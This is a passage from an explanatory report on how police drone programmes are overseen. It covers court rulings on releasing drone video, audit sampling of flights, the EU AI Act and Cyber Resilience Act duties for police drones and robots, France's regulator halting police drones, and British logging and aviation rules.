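- Video from a flight to find out whether a crime has happened, or is happening, is also exempt, even if the police never open a file.
- Video from other flights is not exempt as an investigation record. The court's examples of such calls included a stranded motorist and a mountain lion in a neighbourhood.

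The city could still withhold video in the third group for another reason, such as privacy or the work needed to blur faces. But it had to sort the recordings first and could no longer withhold the whole month of video at once.

This rule gives the public least access to some of the flights that most need checking. Take the San Francisco drone that followed two men in a car until they got out to play basketball. The police had logged the flight as a suspicious person in a vehicle. Under the Chula Vista rule, that video would probably belong to the second group, because the pilot was trying to find out whether a crime was happening. The public could see a drone's search for a mountain lion but not its search for a crime that never took place. (The San Francisco video became public only because of a leak.)

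Full public access to the video would also cause harm, because the men in the car had done nothing wrong and might not want strangers to watch them. An inspector who can see the video but not publish it can check police compliance without exposing the men to the public.

### What each kind of oversight can detect

Councils, the public, inspectors and judges see different parts of a drone programme, so they tend to catch different problems.

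| Oversight | What it can detect | What it usually misses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | A purpose or function that officials do not want | What pilots do after approval | San Francisco's list of uses did not include patrol |
| Public flight logs | Growth, busy areas, missing or vague reasons | What the camera filmed | The city's flight data suggests far more flights than the annual report |
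| Inspectors | Gaps between the policy, the equipment and the flights | Anything in records they do not receive | New York's auditors found undisclosed autonomous functions |
| Courts | Unlawful conduct in a particular case | Flights that nobody knows about or challenges | Chula Vista had to sort its video |

Public logs are cheap to produce and can appear within days, but how much they reveal depends on the categories that police choose. New York's quarterly reports list 817 deployments in the first nine months of 2024 under "public safety, emergency, or other situation" with the Chief of Department's approval, compared with five in 2022. The reports don't show what the drones were doing on those deployments. Another 1,715 deployments are listed only as first-responder flights, which could mean a robbery or a missing child.

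A more useful log would record each flight's time, route, type of call and result, and whether an autonomous function was running. Exact addresses can expose people who called the police about domestic violence, so a department could publish the street block and give the full address only to an inspector.

Courts have the strongest powers because a judge can order the police to produce records and stop an unlawful practice. But courts act only when someone brings a case, and they are slow. Castañares waited more than two years for the appeal court's ruling on a single month of video.

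Inspectors can look for problems that nobody has complained about, and purchasing records are a good place to start. New York's auditors learned about the glass breakers and the self-launching drones from purchase documents and manufacturers' descriptions, without seeing a flight. San Jose's privacy office goes further with the police's number-plate readers and gunshot detectors, checking who has used them and how accurate they are.

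An inspector does not need to review every flight either. If a share p of flights breaks a rule, the chance that a random sample of n flights includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one flight in 20 breaks a rule, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such flight. If only one in 100 does, an inspector would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. At their early-2026 rate, San Francisco police made 60 flights in less than three days and 300 in about two weeks. For each sampled flight, the inspector would have to compare the emergency call, the flight log and the video, and recognise any violation.

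The inspector has to choose which flights to sample, because police who choose them can leave out the worst ones. New York's auditors waited almost seven months for an incomplete set of records. With read-only access to the flight database and stored video, they could have drawn a sample the same day. They would also need the supplier's list of flights, since a flight missing from the department's database may still appear in the supplier's cloud.

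## Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to police forces in all 27 European Union (EU) countries. It sets duties according to what software is for, regardless of the machine it runs on. A drone that identifies faces therefore comes under some of the Act's strictest rules, while most of those rules do not apply to a drone that follows a car. Data protection law covers some of what the Act leaves out. Britain left the EU in 2020 and has no equivalent of the Act, but its police still follow data rules that began as EU law.

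### What the AI Act covers

The Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Biometric identification software compares someone's face, walk or other bodily features with a database to find out who they are. The identification is "remote" when the person takes no active part, as when a drone films a crowd. Police may use it live to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

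Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours.

The Act permits "high-risk" uses if the police and the software's maker meet extra duties. Any remote biometric identification that isn't banned is high-risk, including searches of recorded video. According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, the list of police uses also includes lie detectors and software that judges the reliability of evidence, estimates someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, or profiles people during an investigation. A maker can't take a product off the list just by requiring a person to supervise it, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

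Most of what police robots and drones do is not on the list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of draft examples, a robot or drone that scans a scene for weapons or armed people is not high-risk unless it also uses biometrics. Nottinghamshire's police tested a robot dog with this kind of weapon-recognition camera. Gunshot detectors, number-plate readers and software that spots a fighting stance are also not on the list.

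The examples classify evidence software unevenly. They list software that checks whether a video is fake as high-risk, but not software that sharpens the video or builds a 3D model from it, even though sharpening can add false detail.

Automatic launches are harder to classify. The high-risk list includes software that dispatches emergency services or decides which calls come first. A program that sorts emergency calls and sends a drone to the most urgent would probably count as high-risk. The list may not cover a program that launches a drone when a gunshot detector goes off, because a drone without an officer may not count as an emergency service.

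Software can also be high-risk because it keeps a product safe. Obstacle avoidance on a ground robot might qualify, but since July 2026 the EU has regulated such software mainly through its machinery rules. It already regulated such software on aircraft mainly through aviation rules. The 2026 change does not affect face identification on a robot, which is high-risk because of its purpose.

### Logs, oversight and the rights assessment

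Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the software searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. Makers and police must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The log does not have to include pictures that produced no match. This protects passers-by, but makes it hard for an inspector to tell from the log how often the software missed someone in the database.

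Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, reject its results and stop it "in a safe state". For a drone, that presumably means landing or hovering. The maker must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much, which Parasuraman's volunteers showed in the flight simulator. The article sets no limit on how many machines one person may oversee.

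The European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least two trained people to separately confirm a biometric match before the police act on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A second check could delay the search for a kidnapped child, but a general exemption would also remove the safeguard from cases where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

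The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies must complete before they first use most high-risk systems. A police force must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the national authority that enforces the Act. Since the 2026 changes, a force can reuse parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work, but a data protection assessment written about stored video may not cover what happens when officers stop the wrong person.

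### When the duties start

The limits on live identification have applied since 2 February 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as face identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

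One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell makers how to comply. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Police will have even longer to comply when they use older systems. If a model is on sale before December 2027, its maker can keep selling identical units, and public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to comply unless the design changes significantly. A force could therefore buy a face identification system in 2029 and use it for more than a year without the two-person check, although the limits on live use would still apply.

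### Following a car and identifying a face

The European Commission's draft does not treat locating a car by its shape, colour, make or number plate as biometric identification. Police using a drone to follow a white car by its shape would therefore have almost no duties under the AI Act beyond supporting their staff's understanding of AI. Since the 2026 changes, they no longer have to guarantee that staff reach a particular level of knowledge.

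If the software switched to a similar car, the Act would not have required a log of the switch. This is a serious gap, because misidentifying a car can lead to an armed stop, just as misidentifying a face can.

The car's classification could change if police combined recordings from many flights. The European Commission warns that number-plate data can reveal someone's travel patterns. Software that used drone tracks to work out a driver's habits might count as profiling, which is high-risk. However, the draft does not clearly define when tracking a vehicle becomes profiling its driver.

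Software that follows a person on foot is harder to classify. The draft guidelines treat it as biometric identification if it compares a unique combination of features, such as height, build and walk, with a database, but not if it only follows a red scarf or a suspect's clothing colour and body outline.

A drone might lose a suspect behind a building and then find him again by the way he walks, using software that compares the new video with a record it made two minutes earlier. Under the draft guidelines, data on a single person can be a database, so this temporary record might count as one. A manufacturer could reply that the software was only tracking the suspect, not identifying him. The final guidelines need to settle whether this is identification, because manufacturers otherwise have a reason to call identification "tracking".

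The Act clearly covers drones that identify faces. If a drone does this live, the ban and its three exceptions apply. The Act does not specify how many minutes must pass before a search of recorded video no longer counts as live.

To search recordings for a particular suspect, police need approval from a court or another authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request it within 48 hours. They don't need approval for an "initial identification", such as comparing an attacker's face from a drone video with police records to learn who he is.

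The Commission's examples make that exception hard to apply. Searching transport cameras for a known robbery suspect needs approval, but an airport's first search of its cameras for a wanted person, using pictures from social media, does not. In both cases the police are trying to locate someone, so a force could cite the second example to avoid asking a judge for approval.

| AI Act duty | Drone that follows a car by shape | Drone that identifies a face |
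|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | No | Yes for live use, and for searches of recordings for a suspect after initial identification |
| Automatic logs | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Human oversight | No | Yes, from December 2027, with two people checking each match unless the law exempts police |
| Rights assessment | No | Yes, from December 2027 |

The later dates in the table are for new systems.

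### Police data and connected robots

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers both drones if their video shows recognisable people or number plates that police can link to an owner. Each member country must write the directive into its own law. Police must log it whenever someone collects, changes, views, shares, combines or deletes personal data in an automated system. For viewing and sharing, the log must show the time, the reason and, as far as possible, who was involved.

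A video link without a login would make it very hard to keep such a log. The directive covers data handling but not the drone's flight, so a log could show that an officer opened the video at 14:04 without recording that the software selected a second white car at 14:04:25.

Police must also assess risky uses of data before they begin. They must report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

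The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for makers of connected products. From 11 December 2027, their new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when sold, and makers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act also covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs it to work. Unitree's service that gave out other owners' robot keys would probably be covered.

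Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products, including models already sold. Unitree would not have had to report UniPwn under this rule as soon as researchers contacted the company, because no attacks using it were known. The wider duties to handle flaws and provide updates would have been more useful in that case.

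The Act exempts products that companies develop or modify exclusively for national security or defence. An ordinary robot dog does not become exempt when a police force buys it, though a version built only for an army could be exempt. The Act also exempts products certified under EU aviation safety law. Most small drones do not go through that certification, so the Act probably covers them.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, so its maker does not need a second assessment.

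### How France's regulator stopped police drones

During the Covid lockdown in spring 2020, Paris police used drones to find people gathering outdoors. They said the drones flew at 80 to 100 metres and did not record. In May, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the flights to stop. It found that the drones could zoom in or fly low enough to identify people, and that no regulation authorised the police to process personal data from the drones.

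The French data protection regulator, CNIL, then investigated the Interior Ministry's drones. Its inspectors asked for a test flight and found that people in the video could be identified. The ministry had developed software to blur them, but the drone sent the video to the ministry before the software ran, and staff could switch off the blurring. The ministry had also failed to carry out an impact assessment or inform the public.

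In January 2021 CNIL, which could not fine the state, reprimanded the ministry and ordered it to stop the flights until France had a legal framework for them. The following year, parliament authorised police drones but banned them from recording sound or using facial recognition. Police must delete recordings within seven days unless they are needed for legal proceedings.

### British rules and trials

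Section 62 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 requires police to log the same six kinds of activity as the EU directive. The section originally required the logs to show why someone had viewed or shared personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that requirement, but the logs must still show the date, the time and, as far as possible, the person's identity.

The government argued that writing down reasons wasted officers' time, and estimated that stopping would save 1.5 million hours a year. It also argued that someone misusing data was unlikely to record the true reason. That is probably right, but even a false reason can help an investigator, who can compare it with the emergency call and the flight. Without a recorded reason, the investigator has to work out from other records why an officer opened a drone's video.

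A drone that identifies faces would fall under general British law. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where to use it. The cameras in that case were on the ground, but the same objection could apply to a drone.

Drone pilots in the UK normally have to keep their drones in sight. To fly one out of sight, police need an operational authorisation from the aviation regulator, the CAA. Since April 2025 applicants have used a standard method called UK SORA to assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. A force can reduce the danger to aircraft by flying close to buildings or railways, where helicopters and planes rarely go. The authorisation concerns flight safety, so the force still has to decide whether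 it may film someone's garden and how long it can keep the video.

London's Metropolitan Police began a drone-as-first-responder (DFR) trial from a rooftop in Islington in late 2025. The National Police Chiefs' Council has been involved in other drone trials. Police need aviation permission for these flights and must log access to any personal data in their systems.

### Who keeps the logs, and who can inspect them

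In the EU and Britain, national law requires every police force, and any company that processes personal data for it, to log access to that data. The United States has no general law of this kind for drone video, so any duty to log access there depends on state and city rules, contracts and the FBI's policy for its own data.

European and British data protection regulators can demand these logs from any force without a complaint. In the United States, that power depends on local law, and even New York's inspector general received only some of the drone records it requested. EU bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain AI Act documents through the authority that enforces the Act. The public has less access. San Francisco publishes data on its police drone flights, while only officials will be able to see police entries in the EU's database of high-risk AI systems.
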